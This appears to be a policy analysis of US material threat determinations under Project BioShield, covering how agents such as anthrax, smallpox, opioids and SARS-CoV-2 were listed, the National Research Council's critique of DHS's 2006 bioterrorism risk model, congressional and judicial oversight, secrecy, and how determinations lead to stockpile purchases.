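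Multidrug-resistant anthrax has its own determination. HHS used the term "enhanced agent" for a traditional agent that someone has modified to be more harmful or to get around existing medicines, and gave antibiotic-resistant bacteria as its example. Antibiotics are the first line of defense after an anthrax attack, so a resistant strain could make much of the stockpile useless. An antitoxin might still work, because it acts on the toxin rather than the bacteria.

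There is no public record of an attack with such a strain, but the reported Soviet work suggests that a large state program could produce the strain. There is also no public sign that any terrorist group had a resistant strain, so for terrorists the finding was a judgement about what they might manage to make or obtain. The same reasoning seems to apply to the other bacteria on the list, since scientists could in principle modify any of them in the same way, but none of them has a second entry.

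### Smallpox

Smallpox also had a determination by July 2005, but the evidence behind it was very different. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the virus. An attacker would have to steal the virus, find a hidden stock or build it from its genetic sequence. There was no public evidence that any terrorist group had done any of these.

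The potential consequences were the stronger part of the case. Smallpox spreads from person to person, and the United States stopped vaccinating children routinely in the early 1970s, so most younger Americans have not been vaccinated. HHS said in 2007 that there was still no treatment for people who already had symptoms. By then the stockpile held enough vaccine for every American, but people with weakened immune systems could not safely take it in advance.

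An estimate of how many people the attack itself exposes captures only the beginning of a smallpox epidemic. Suppose a release infects 100 people and each infected person infects three others. After three rounds of spread, the total is

100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000.

The release accounts for only one infection in 40. The number of other infections depends on how quickly doctors recognize the disease and vaccinate people around each patient. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so its exposure estimate covers nearly everyone at risk. Homeland Security's smallpox scenario is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it accounted for spread between people or left that to the health department.

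The smallpox assessment that Homeland Security began in 2010 was almost certainly an update. HHS wrote in 2007 that Homeland Security had estimated exposures for every agent with a determination, which included smallpox. HHS called these studies "population threat assessments," but described them in nearly the same words that GAO later used for material threat assessments. HHS had also finished a smallpox casualty model by June 2011. Its officials had not yet seen the new assessment in May, so the model must have used earlier figures. Neither department has said publicly what had changed since the first study, or whether the new one estimated that more or fewer people would be exposed.

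### Opioids and a coronavirus

For two of the later additions, preparing for an attack overlaps with responding to an existing emergency. Opioid overdoses were already killing tens of thousands of Americans a year when BARDA made the case for treating opioids as a weapon. BARDA wrote in a July 2023 notice, quoted in Filter's *Fentanyl Doomsday Prepping*, that synthetic opioids such as fentanyl threaten national security "if purposely released as a chemical weapon." In the same notice, BARDA justified buying an overdose antidote as a response to the current public health emergency.

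Filter, which covers drug policy and is highly critical of the drug war, argues that talk of fentanyl attacks frightens people and gives officials access to counterterrorism money. It adds that researchers have debunked the idea that people overdose from passive exposure. That point is fair for stories about police officers collapsing after touching the drug, but the Moscow theater is a serious counterexample for aerosols in enclosed spaces. It is much less clear whether a terrorist group could repeat what Russian security forces did there. A senior defense official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that sarin or mustard gas would be far more feasible to make.

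In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order designating fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction, according to Filter. That order is separate from the material threat determination for opioids, which were on the list by 2024.

Homeland Security added SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to the list after it had caused a pandemic. Koblitz and Clissold report that both departments confirmed in April 2020 that the virus had no determination. On October 22 the Food and Drug Administration gave the maker of remdesivir, a COVID-19 treatment, a voucher for faster review of another drug. According to FDA's *21st Century Cures Act*, a company can receive this type of voucher only for a product against an agent that Homeland Security has determined to be a material threat. The Secretary must therefore have made the finding in those six months, but Koblitz and Clissold could find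 no public announcement of it.

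## How reliable are the assessments behind the determinations?

The best public evidence concerns how Homeland Security ranks agents, and it casts doubt on the first ranking. In 2006 the department asked the National Research Council to review its new bioterrorism risk assessment. The council's final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), found mathematical mistakes, needlessly complicated models and a more basic problem with how the assessment represented terrorists. It recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until Homeland Security had corrected it.

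These findings apply only indirectly to the material threat assessments of single agents. The committee received no briefing on those assessments, according to the chapter that describes the model, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. A faulty ranking could still lead the department to study the wrong agents, but it cannot have influenced the four determinations made before it.

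### How the 2006 model worked

The model was an event tree, a diagram that starts at one point and splits wherever events could go more than one way. It had 17 steps. The first few covered how often a group would try to attack and which of eight kinds of target, 28 agents and nine ways of spreading the agent it would choose. Later steps covered acquiring, producing, drying and transporting the agent, and at five points the authorities might stop the attack or detect it. Each complete path through the tree was a scenario.

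Experts, most of them from the contractor, Battelle, supplied a probability for every branch. Software multiplied the probabilities along each path, multiplied the result by the deaths expected at the end of it, and added up the paths for each agent. Even assuming that the attackers had chosen a particular agent, a typical path had a probability of around 1 in 10 billion. It ended in tens of thousands of deaths or more. With 30,000 deaths, such a path adds

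0.0000000001 × 30,000 = 0.000003

expected deaths. The smallest tree had 1,184 paths and the largest had 192,928, so an agent's total came from a great many tiny contributions. The experts were unsure of their numbers, so the software ran each agent's tree 500 times, drawing slightly different probabilities each time, and reported an average and a range.

Some of the expert opinions affected the rankings far more than others. Experts estimated a roughly 80 percent chance that attackers would choose one of three agents. An agent could therefore rank high mainly because experts expected terrorists to pick it, and someone who read only the executive summary could not tell. The committee wanted Homeland Security to print these probabilities next to the results.

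### Treating an attacker's choices as chance

Engineers developed this method to study accidents at nuclear power plants. Richard Denning of Battelle told the committee in August 2006 that adapting it to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward," according to slides that DHS (2008) later attached to its reply. The committee disagreed. Unlike a failing reactor valve, a terrorist can time an attack to do the most damage and can choose one the country has not prepared for.

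In the 2006 model, the probability of each terrorist decision was an input. The National Research Council argued that it should be an output, which analysts would derive from what the attacker wants and can observe. If scientists discovered that an agent was much more effective than they had thought, the model would predict more deaths from it, but the probability that terrorists would choose it would stay the same.

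An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for a stockpile. Suppose that someone is going to attack. There is a 0.7 probability that they use agent A, which would cause 100 units of harm, and a 0.3 probability that they use agent B, which would cause 80. The expected harm is

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94.

The government then buys a countermeasure that cuts the harm from A to 10. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected harm falls to

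0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 31.

An attacker who knows about the purchase and can make either agent will use B, and the harm will be 80, even though the purchase seems to have removed two thirds of the danger.

The fixed probabilities also distort the next decision. Suppose that a second countermeasure would cut the harm from B to 10 as well:

| Countermeasures in the stockpile | Expected harm with fixed probabilities | Harm if the attacker always picks the more damaging agent |
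|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 100 |
| Against A | 31 | 80 |
| Against A and B | 10 | 10 |

With fixed probabilities, the first purchase prevents 63 units of harm and the second only 21, so an official with a tight budget might reasonably stop after the first. Against an attacker who adapts, the first prevents 20 and the second 70, so stopping after the first would lose most of the benefit.

Five committee members repeated the argument in a journal, using the September 11 attacks as an example. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) argues that experts would have given small probabilities to al Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as a target and airliners as the weapon, and that multiplying those by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This version is less convincing, because multiplying a small probability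 by a large loss is the standard way to calculate an expected loss, and a low estimate is not necessarily wrong just because the event later happened. The problem with the 2006 model was that its probabilities did not respond to changes in the country's defenses.

The committee proposed several replacements in another chapter, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. One has three stages. The government first chooses its defenses, which are too large to hide. The attacker sees them and picks the attack that will do the most damage. The government then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. Analysts look for the set of defenses that minimizes the damage from the attacker's best option. The committee cited a captured al Qaeda training manual as evidence that at least one group wanted to cause as much damage as it could.

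### Homeland Security's reply

DHS (2008) said in a technical review of a draft of the report that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' goals and likely decisions when they estimated the probabilities. One committee member had agreed at a February 2007 meeting that analysts could do this.

Homeland Security also objected to models in which the attacker always does the most damage, because terrorists would have to know, early in a plot, which choices would eventually kill the most people. The US government could not always predict that itself, even after a decade of building specialized models. A realistic model would need data on how much damage terrorists *think* each option would do, which the department said did not exist.

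The committee intended its approach to give a cautious estimate, not to predict what terrorists would do. If attackers have a goal other than killing as many people as possible, the defender ends up better off than in the model. This is a fair defense of using the method to decide how bad an attack could be, but it is less helpful for dividing a budget, because a worst-case model can lead to spending on an agent that no real group can make.

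The example above can show what the two sides were disagreeing about. Let *s* be the share of would-be users of agent A who switch to B once the country has a countermeasure against A. The expected harm is then

31 + 49*s*.

The harm is 31 if nobody switches, as in the model with fixed probabilities, 55.5 if half do, and 80 if everyone does. Homeland Security was right that nobody had good data on *s*. But keeping the probabilities fixed means assuming that *s* is zero, which seems the least plausible value for an attacker who is paying attention.

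Homeland Security also commissioned a note from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who defended event trees as a useful way to break a complicated problem into parts. They acknowledged that analysts have to reassess the probabilities whenever the country introduces a new defense, which concedes much of the committee's point. Reassessing them would also be laborious, since the 2006 tree needed at least 5,448 probabilities for each agent.

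The two analysts also polled seven experts. Five agreed that event trees were useful for studying terrorism. The other two had reservations about relying on them exclusively, but wanted to add other methods rather than discard event trees. One of the five, John Garrick, had overseen the outside review of the committee's report, according to the National Academies. The poll is decent evidence that the method was respectable, but it doesn't show that Homeland Security had used it well, because the questions were about event trees in general and the experts did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment.

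The committee may have accepted some of this. The draft, as DHS quotes it, called the method the "wrong framework" for risks that depend on an intelligent opponent's choices. The final chapter on improvements says event trees *alone* are insufficient and recommends also exploring other models. It still advises against using the 2006 assessment for decisions until DHS has fixed it.

### The other faults

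Homeland Security reported each agent's risk as a share of the total for all agents. The National Research Council objected that this hides changes in the total. If expected deaths from every agent fell by two-thirds, the country would be much safer, but the reported shares would stay the same.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the department had explained this calculation, and both seem to have been right. Homeland Security had stated what it divided by, but the committee wanted the number itself, which would have let it recover the expected deaths. The department said that the White House staff who used the assessment wanted relative risks, and that it could undo the step with the "push of a button." Doing so would have been helpful, because a list of relative risks cannot show whether even the most dangerous agent on it justifies spending a billion dollars or nothing.

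The clearest mathematical error in the 2006 assessment concerned repeated attacks. If each attack after an initial success succeeds with probability λ, and the attacker continues until one fails, the expected number of successful attacks, including the first, is 1 / (1 − λ), or 10 when λ is 0.9. The assessment's formula gave 1.25, and a correction Battelle later offered gave 91. Homeland Security admitted the mistake but said it did not affect the ranking, because it scaled every agent's risk equally and so disappeared when the department divided by the total. That reasoning is correct if the error did scale every agent's risk equally.

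Homeland Security probably had the better argument about the spread of disease. The committee said the epidemic model was more detailed than the available data could support. The department replied that the committee had examined a model planned for 2008, and that the 2006 assessment had used this type of model for only the six contagious agents. Parnell and colleagues nonetheless gave anthrax, which is not one of the six, as an example of an agent without enough data for the model.

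Two checks on the 2006 results are weaker than they look. Homeland Security had also ranked the agents with a simpler scoring method, which it said confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities. This shows the ranking did not depend entirely on the event tree, but two methods can agree because both use the same mistaken opinions about terrorists. The committee's report was peer reviewed, but the department pointed out that the reviewers could not read the classified assessment. They had to rely on the committee's description of it.

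### What later versions changed

DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations," which left the department to decide which ones qualified. The 2008 version of the assessment added economic and agricultural losses, among other things, but Parnell and colleagues said that none of its changes would have changed their committee's judgment of the method.

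Another full version followed in 2010. Homeland Security then published only a series of limited reports, in 2012. Its managers told the analysts to address the criticisms before producing another full assessment, which came out in May 2017. GAO reports that the 2017 assessment covered 37 agents and more than 5 billion scenarios, of which over 600,000 had predicted effects.

The most important addition was a set of "adversary-decision models," in which attackers choose whatever best serves their goals. Officials said they used these models to estimate how terrorists would select targets and transport materials. The new version also recorded whether each expert's answer came from official reporting or personal opinion.

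Homeland Security told GAO that it had acted on 12 of the committee's 13 recommendations. It rejected the other, which was to replace the ranges of probabilities with single numbers. GAO did not check whether the changes solved the problems. Only 15 experts had contributed, and officials wanted more to take part. The committee had asked for a simpler model, but the later model had more agents, more ways of spreading them and more targets than the 2006 version.

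GAO's description of the new model leaves unclear whether attackers in it switch agents when the government stockpiles a drug, which is the most important question for BioShield. A model could accurately represent how attackers choose between a stadium and a subway station but still treat their choice between anthrax and plague as fixed.

### What is possible and what attackers can do

Another criticism is that officials focus too much on what is technically possible and too little on what real groups want and are able to do. Its strongest source is May 2006 testimony by the director of the National Counterproliferation Center, which coordinates US intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. He said the main questions about this threat were about the intentions and capabilities of actual adversaries, and were not highly technical. Focusing on technology alone, he said, could lead people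 to "speculate on nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality."

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) quotes this testimony and applies it to Homeland Security. It argues that the department's process emphasized vulnerabilities and severe attacks but considered little of what anyone knew about adversaries. As a result, the process did not indicate how worried the country should be about bioterrorism compared with other dangers, including natural disease.

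That is a little unfair as a description of the ranking, since analysts did use intelligence to produce it. It fits the material threat assessments better, because they start from a severe attack and leave out how likely it is.

Homeland Security itself gave one of the best arguments against taking such scenarios literally when it told the National Research Council that it was unrealistic to assume terrorists would find the most damaging attack. It said that a biological attack involves many complex and unintuitive steps, and that even a technically competent group would be unlikely to analyze its options in much detail. If so, most real attacks would do less harm than the ones in the material threat assessments. Severe scenarios still make sense for planning a stockpile, but the number of people exposed in one is weak evidence of what terrorists can do.

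The usual reply is that intent is very hard to observe. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts that a capabilities-based approach is understandable, and to some extent necessary, because there is so little relevant intelligence. Ezell and von Winterfeldt, in the note that DHS commissioned, described attack probabilities as "by far the hardest" part of the analysis. The anthrax letters, which the Justice Department traced to a scientist at a US Army laboratory, illustrate the difficulty.

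Intent can also change faster than a company can make a vaccine. The 2004 BioShield Act let the government sign a contract up to eight years before it expected delivery, and Congress raised that limit to ten years in 2013. In that time, a group could form, recruit a microbiologist and obtain a dangerous strain. A government that waits for proof of intent before it orders a vaccine may not get it until long after an attack.

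This is a strong argument for preparing early, but it is most persuasive for agents whose countermeasures take many years to develop and whose use in an attack takes little time to prepare. The government can wait longer if a suitable drug is already on the market. It can also wait longer if attackers would need years of production and testing, because they might reveal themselves by buying equipment or recruiting people. Judging how much warning to expect requires information about real groups, so intent is still worth trying to assess even though it is difficult to observe.

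### Did anyone use the assessments?

An assessment can be accurate and still make no difference. According to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), Homeland Security had spent at least $70 million since 2004 on more than 20 assessments. That count almost certainly includes material threat assessments, since the department had issued only seven terrorism risk assessments by mid-2011. GAO examined whether the department had used them in its plans for responding to attacks, and in a selection of its programs for detecting or responding to them:

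| | Used directly | Used indirectly or in part, according to officials | Not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 response plans | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 7 detection and response programs | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The influence reported in the middle column is doubtful. For all seven plans and three of the five programs, officials could not document how the assessments had influenced them, so GAO could not verify that they had. GAO did find that the plans were generally consistent with the assessments, but a plan could be consistent with them without having been influenced by them. For two of the three plans in the last column, officials said they had not known that the assessments existed.

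These numbers are weak evidence about whether the assessments were accurate. The planners behind the two plans that drew directly on the assessments considered them more accurate than the department's earlier assumptions. The health department also uses the assessments to decide which medicines to buy, which GAO was not measuring here. Still, one would expect a department that spends $70 million on studies of possible attacks to use them in planning for those attacks.

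GAO recommended written procedures on when and how officials should use the assessments, and Homeland Security agreed. In April 2016 the department told GAO that it had put the procedures on hold indefinitely while it developed new tools to estimate how much each of 102 programs could reduce the risk. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

### A false alarm or a threat deterred?

No large anthrax attack followed the letters of 2001, but an outsider cannot tell why from the absence of an attack alone. Perhaps no terrorist group was able to carry one out, in which case the alarm was exaggerated. A capable group may also have given up because the country had stockpiled antibiotics and vaccine, or switched to explosives, or the police may have caught it early.

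Even 20 years without an attack would do little to distinguish an annual risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000. The chance of no attack in that time is 82 percent at the higher risk and 98 percent at the lower. That outcome is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely under the lower estimate, although the two estimates differ by a factor of ten and could justify very different budgets.

Deterrence makes the problem worse. Suppose the annual chance of an attack was 1 in 100 until a new stockpile reduced it to 1 in 1,000. After the purchase, the country should expect the same record as if the chance had always been 1 in 1,000. Nobody could use that record to distinguish the two cases, however many years passed without an attack.

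To tell them apart, an outsider would need evidence from the attackers, including whether they knew about the stockpile, since a secret one cannot deter anybody. Captured records would be good evidence of deterrence if they showed that a group had started work on anthrax, learned about the stockpile and abandoned the project for that reason. If the records showed instead that the group gave up because it could not grow the bacteria, then the stockpile did not deter it, and the threat from that group would look smaller than officials had feared.

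Such evidence is rare. The Allies learned that Germany had no biological weapons program because they won the war, but governments can seldom investigate a terrorist group so thoroughly, and they may classify what they find. A lack of records is also hard to interpret, because a careful group would avoid keeping them.

Officials can test part of an assessment without waiting for an attack. The National Research Council suggested checking scenarios by red teaming, in which people play terrorists with limited money and information. If several capable teams cannot design a workable attack, the scenario is probably too pessimistic. Success would make it more credible but would not show that any real group intends to try.

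The people best placed to call something a false alarm have little reason to do so. Homeland Security's BioWatch program collects air samples in more than 30 cities to detect a biological attack. Mauroni (2026) writes in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* that nobody wanted to shut it down, despite its obvious flaws, because they could be blamed if an attack followed that it might have detected. An official who thought an agent no longer belonged on the material threat list would probably have the same worry. An agent's staying on the list for 20 years is therefore weak evidence that the threat remains.

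## Who can check, challenge or withdraw a determination?

Nobody outside the executive branch has to approve a material threat determination, and no law sets a date for reconsidering one. The Secretary of Homeland Security must consult other departments beforehand and inform Congress afterwards. Further scrutiny happens only if someone with access to the classified assessments decides to ask questions.

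### What Congress receives

The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* names the four committees that must get prompt notice of a determination. These are the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and the House Committee on Homeland Security. The notice only has to state "that a determination has been made" and can leave out the assessment, the estimated number of people exposed and the Secretary's reasons. The committees can ask for this information, hold hearings or try to cut the program's funding, but the determination does not need their consent.

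Congress has tightened the reporting rule twice. The 2004 Act required only prompt notice to certain committees. In 2019 Congress named the present four committees and added the yearly submission of all current determinations, and in 2022 it set the March 15 deadline. The yearly submission is probably more useful for oversight than prompt notice, because a committee can compare it with the previous one and see whether an agent has disappeared. The Secretary must give prompt notice only when making a determination. Read literally, the rule would let the Secretary withdraw one in April and not tell Congress until the following March.

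The statute requires more when the government buys a medicine than when it decides that an agent is a threat:

| | Material threat determination | Purchase with the Special Reserve Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to Congress | Prompt notice of each determination, plus a yearly list | Notice of each decision to use the fund |
| Reasons | None required | Where available, the reasons for rejecting other suppliers |
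| Scheduled outside review | None | GAO reviews changes to the stockpile every five years |
| Time limit | None | Contracts of up to five years, or ten for a first award, with renewals of up to five |

GAO's five-yearly review must cover whether the health department had a scientific justification for what it bought against "the identified threat," so it takes the threat as given. GAO could conclude that the government had bought the wrong anthrax vaccine, but the statute does not require it to consider whether anthrax should still be listed as a threat.

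Until 2016, the fund could pay for a product only if the President had approved a joint recommendation from the two Secretaries. Congress then removed that step, which had given someone who doubted the threat a chance to block the purchase.

### Can a determination end?

The statute does not mention withdrawing a determination, but the Secretary probably has the power to do so. The law requires the Secretary to assess threats "on an ongoing basis," and the yearly submission covers "current" determinations, a word that would add little if every determination were permanent.

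It is much less clear what would justify a withdrawal. Suppose a company develops a cheap and very effective treatment for tularemia, and every hospital stocks it. One could argue that tularemia is no longer a material threat because an attack would now kill few people, or that it still is because an attack is as easy as before and the country is safe only while hospitals keep buying the drug. Officials seem to take the second view, since smallpox is still on the list even though the stockpile already held enough vaccine for every American in 2007.

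FDA's *Material Threat Medical Countermeasure Priority Review Vouchers* (2018), draft guidance for drug companies, has a heading on how agents are "added to or subtracted from the list." The text under it explains who may make a determination, but not how or why anyone would remove one.

No withdrawal of a determination has been publicly documented. The only known candidate is Junin virus, which is absent from ASPR's current list, but that may mean only that it is no longer a priority. Anyone with access to the yearly submissions to Congress could probably check quickly whether its determination was withdrawn.

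If a determination were withdrawn, the health department would generally lose the use of the Special Reserve Fund for that agent, but it could still buy medicines with the stockpile's ordinary budget, as it did for years with nerve agent antidotes. Drug companies would have more to lose, since one might be several years into developing a drug that has no other likely buyer.

That is a good argument against a short expiry date, such as the 90 days for a public health emergency declaration, but a weaker one against a scheduled review. At present an agent stays on the list if officials do nothing, and they have little reason to risk removing it. If the Secretary had to reaffirm each determination every five years, someone would at least have to re-examine the evidence, and the determination could stay in force during the review.

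### Could a court review one?

The U.S. Code describes three decisions in the BioShield provisions as "committed to agency discretion," a phrase that generally prevents courts from reviewing them. All three belong to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and all concern purchases:

- deciding that a new product is safer, more effective or otherwise better for preparedness, so that the fund can buy it after already buying a different product for the same purpose
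- setting the total quantity the government needs, when it contracts with several companies and offers them premiums linked to the priority of their deliveries
- extending the deadline for companies to submit proposals

Congress expressly protected some decisions from lawsuits, including the extension of a deadline, but the material threat determination is not one of them. A court could reasonably infer that Congress did not mean to protect it.

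A lawsuit would still be difficult to win. Even when a law doesn't use that phrase, courts sometimes treat a decision as a matter of agency discretion if the law gives them no standard to judge it by, and "sufficient to affect national security" gives them little. Most of the evidence is classified, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. The person suing would also have to show a concrete injury. A company that lost a sale because an agent had no determination might be able to show one, but a taxpayer who thinks the list is too long probably could not.

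A complaint about procedure would be more likely to succeed than one disputing the threat itself, because a judge can check whether the Secretary consulted the health department without deciding how dangerous plague is. No court seems to have ruled on a determination, though, so all of this is inference from the text of the law.

### What the 2011 audit found

Consultation is the only formal check that takes place before the Secretary decides. In its 2011 audit, GAO found that this consultation had varied widely. Homeland Security had used at least four different processes for the 17 material threat assessments it produced between 2004 and 2010.

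Homeland Security began most of the assessments by discussing with the health department whether a new study was needed and what scenario it should cover. For some, it then held two workshops with other agencies, one on the proposed approach and one on the draft. For others, it held only the workshop on the draft. In one case, which GAO did not identify, it held neither a preliminary discussion nor a workshop.

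A Homeland Security official described the processes as ad hoc. He said that the department sometimes skipped workshops to save money on travel and other costs, and that when there was no workshop, it contacted experts in other agencies directly. Yet these studies could give companies access to a fund of more than $5 billion.

The department had no written procedures for the assessments, and officials told GAO that coordination had relied on personal relationships. The health department also had no written procedures for its casualty models. Its officials said that their methods were still changing and that the agents differed too much for a template. GAO replied that written procedures could specify who contributes to a draft and who reviews it, while leaving the modelers free to improve their methods.

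The health department would not sign Homeland Security's 2008 memorandum, partly because it wanted more say over the assumptions. Homeland Security considered reviving the memorandum in January 2011 but decided to deal with the matter in a broader plan.

The health department could register its disagreement by refusing to sign a determination, but it could not stop one. It had more influence at the next stage, where it decides which medicines are necessary. That stage is an awkward place to settle a dispute about assumptions, because the department bases its own casualty estimates on the exposure figures it was disputing.

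An informal process makes the results harder to compare. If one agent received a determination and another did not, the second may have been less dangerous, or Homeland Security may have asked different people about it. An informal process can still produce a good assessment, and GAO examined coordination, not whether the numbers were right. The audit also does not show that Homeland Security broke the law, which does not define "consultation."

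### How GAO closed its recommendations

GAO made three recommendations and later closed all of them as implemented. The most important result, according to GAO's record, was a plan for conducting material threat assessments and issuing determinations, which set out each department's role and the procedures. Homeland Security's head of science and technology signed it in October 2012 and the health department's preparedness chief signed it in November, more than a year after Homeland Security's first target date of September 2011.

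By then the BioShield Act was more than eight years old, and the 14 determinations that GAO had counted in 2011 had already been made. The two departments also agreed in May 2013 to share expertise and data for modeling the response to an attack. By February 2014, both had signed a separate strategy for involving other agencies in the terrorism risk assessments.

The evidence for closing the other two recommendations was weaker. GAO had asked the health department to write procedures for its own casualty models, and the department cited the 2012 plan for Homeland Security's assessments as proof that it had them. GAO had also asked the department to decide whether to renew the agreement among the departments that take part in PHEMCE. GAO closed that recommendation after receiving a memorandum between the health department and three of its own agencies, CDC, the National Institutes of Health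 and the Food and Drug Administration. Unless GAO's list of signatories is incomplete, the memorandum did not bind any other department.

GAO wrote that the 2012 plan addressed "the spirit of our recommendation." GAO recorded that officials signed the plan, but not whether they followed it. The coronavirus determination of 2020 would be a good test of whether they did, since Homeland Security must have made it quickly and during a pandemic. There seems to be no public audit of how it did so.

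### The list that companies could not find

Congressional committees and GAO can see classified assessments. Drug companies and independent scientists mostly have to work from a list of names, and in 2018 the biotechnology industry was not sure it had the whole list.

Companies needed to know which agents were on the list of material threats because of the vouchers for faster drug review that Congress created in 2016. Each voucher shortened a review by about four months, and companies could sell them. A company could get one only if the agent its product targeted was on the list on the day FDA approved the product. In its 2018 draft guidance, FDA told companies to check PHEMCE's published list of high-priority threats, or to write to FDA or the health department about a specific agent.

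BIO, the industry's trade association, pointed out that this was a list of priorities with some entries marked as material threats. BIO wrote that it was unclear whether the list "contains the entire DHS material threat list." It asked FDA to say where companies could find an up-to-date version of Homeland Security's own list (Brennan, 2018, *BIO and Emergent Seek Clarity on Medical Countermeasure PRV Draft Guidance*).

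Today, a company with a promising drug for Junin virus cannot tell from the published list whether the virus still has a determination. The answer affects whether the government could use the Special Reserve Fund to buy the drug.

FDA still labels the guidance a draft. Its page on the voucher program still refers readers to the 2022 edition of PHEMCE's list, although ASPR has published a 2024 edition. For questions about specific agents, FDA directs readers to one of its offices. That may be enough for a company with one drug and one agent in mind, but it does not help a researcher who wants to know how many determinations there are or whether any have ended.

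FDA awarded nine vouchers between 2018 and 2023. Each confirmed that some agent was a material threat, and the one for remdesivir revealed the coronavirus determination. FDA's authority to award vouchers ended after October 1, 2023, so outsiders can no longer learn about determinations from new awards.

### How much needs to be secret?

The government has a serious reason to keep the assessments classified. Each one describes a severe but plausible attack in enough detail to model it, so publishing it would help an attacker plan. Even a short explanation could be dangerous if it revealed, for example, that the country had no good treatment for a particular agent.

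Congress considered this concern elsewhere in the U.S. Code. The health department must have a process for publishing its assessments of which countermeasures are available and appropriate, but it can withhold anything that would "tend to reveal public health vulnerabilities." Agencies also cannot release the locations of stockpile materials under the freedom of information law. In 2019 Congress extended that ban to information about the stockpile's contents or the government's ability to deploy them, if releasing it could compromise national security.

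This is a convincing case for hiding the scenarios, the doses and the estimated number of people exposed, but a much weaker one for hiding the list of agents. GAO printed all 14 names in a public report in 2011, and ASPR publishes most or all of the current ones. An attacker who already knows that plague is on the list would learn very little from the date of the determination. An attacker might learn more from news of a withdrawal, which could suggest that the government was about to stop restocking a medicine.

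GAO writes a classified review of the stockpile every five years, and Congress requires it to provide an unclassified version within six months. Homeland Security could do something similar for determinations by publishing when the Secretary made each one, when officials last reviewed it, and whether the main change since then was in what they knew about the agent or about possible attackers. Scientists would need far more than that to check the models, but people outside government could at least tell whether anyone had reconsidered a finding from 2005.

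## How does a determination lead to the purchase of drugs and vaccines?

A determination allows the health department to buy countermeasures with the Special Reserve Fund, but does not require it to. After the Secretary of Homeland Security makes the determination, the Secretary of Health and Human Services has to make several more decisions, Congress has to provide money, and a company has to produce a countermeasure that works.

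Many determinations led to no purchase from the fund for years. According to the Congressional Research Service, by June 2014 the health department had awarded BioShield contracts for 12 products, all against anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, nerve agents, or radiological and nuclear agents. It had awarded none for plague, tularemia or Ebola, which had been on the list of material threats since at least 2007.

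### The steps after the finding

The U.S. Code puts the remaining decisions in roughly this order:

| Step | Who decides | How the process can stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Assess what exposure would do to public health, and whether countermeasures are necessary | Health Secretary | The Secretary decides that they are not |
| Assess which countermeasures are available and appropriate | Health Secretary, after consulting Homeland Security | Existing medicines are good enough, or nothing suitable is in development |
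| Decide that a specific product belongs in the stockpile and that the fund should pay for it | Health Secretary, after consulting Homeland Security | The data do not suggest that the product will win approval within ten years, or nobody could make enough of it in that time |
| Sign a contract | Health department and a company | The fund is short of money, or no company accepts the terms |
| Deliver the product | Company | The product fails in development |

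At the third step, the Secretary must also work out how much of the product the stockpile needs and consider whether the product has a significant commercial market.

The fund may be able to buy some products without a determination. It can pay only for a "security countermeasure," and most products meet that definition because they work against an agent that Homeland Security has found to be a material threat. But the definition also covers products that FDA has authorized for emergency use, and that part does not mention material threats. Read literally, it would let the fund buy such a product against an agent with no determination. But the Congressional Research Service describes BioShield contracts as available only for agents with a determination, so this may be more of a drafting quirk than a real alternative.

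The government had long bought nerve agent antidotes with the stockpile's ordinary budget, but it did not sign its first BioShield contract for a nerve agent product, a drug to stop seizures, until September 2013. By June 2014, the Congressional Research Service had listed volatile nerve agents and cyanides as material threats. Both are also on the 2024 list, so their determinations were at least ten years old by then.

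### The President's part

In 2016, Congress removed the requirement that the President approve each purchase. The Health Secretary now needs only to consult Homeland Security before deciding that a product is suitable. The President still has a role in an optional earlier step, for countermeasures that the two Secretaries consider appropriate but that nobody has developed, that are unavailable, or that FDA has approved only for other uses. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretaries "may jointly submit" a proposal to the President for a public call to develop such a countermeasure. As far as is practicable, the proposal must estimate the quantity and price and set minimum standards of safety and effectiveness. If the President approves, the Secretaries announce the call and commit the fund to buying the first product that meets the conditions.

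The President therefore used to approve every purchase and now approves a public promise, which the Secretaries can choose not to make. Such a promise could help a company that has not started work, because the company would learn roughly what the government wanted and what it expected to pay. The promise still depends on Congress providing the money.

### From people exposed to courses ordered

The size of the order depends heavily on the attack scenario that Homeland Security chose for its material threat assessment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario exposes 200,000 people to an agent and 10 percent of them fall ill. Doctors can reach 75 percent of the sick in time for a particular drug to help. Planners add 20 percent to allow for courses that end up in the wrong city or spoil. The government then needs

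200,000 × 0.10 × 0.75 × 1.20 = 18,000 courses.

At $4,000 a course, 18,000 courses cost $72 million. The health department paid about $4,000 for each dose of the anthrax antitoxin raxibacumab.

Now suppose that Homeland Security models a larger release, which exposes 400,000 people to the same mix of doses:

| | Original scenario | Larger scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 200,000 | 400,000 |
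| Courses needed | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| Cost with an empty stockpile | $72 million | $144 million |
| Courses to order if the stockpile already holds 6,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 |

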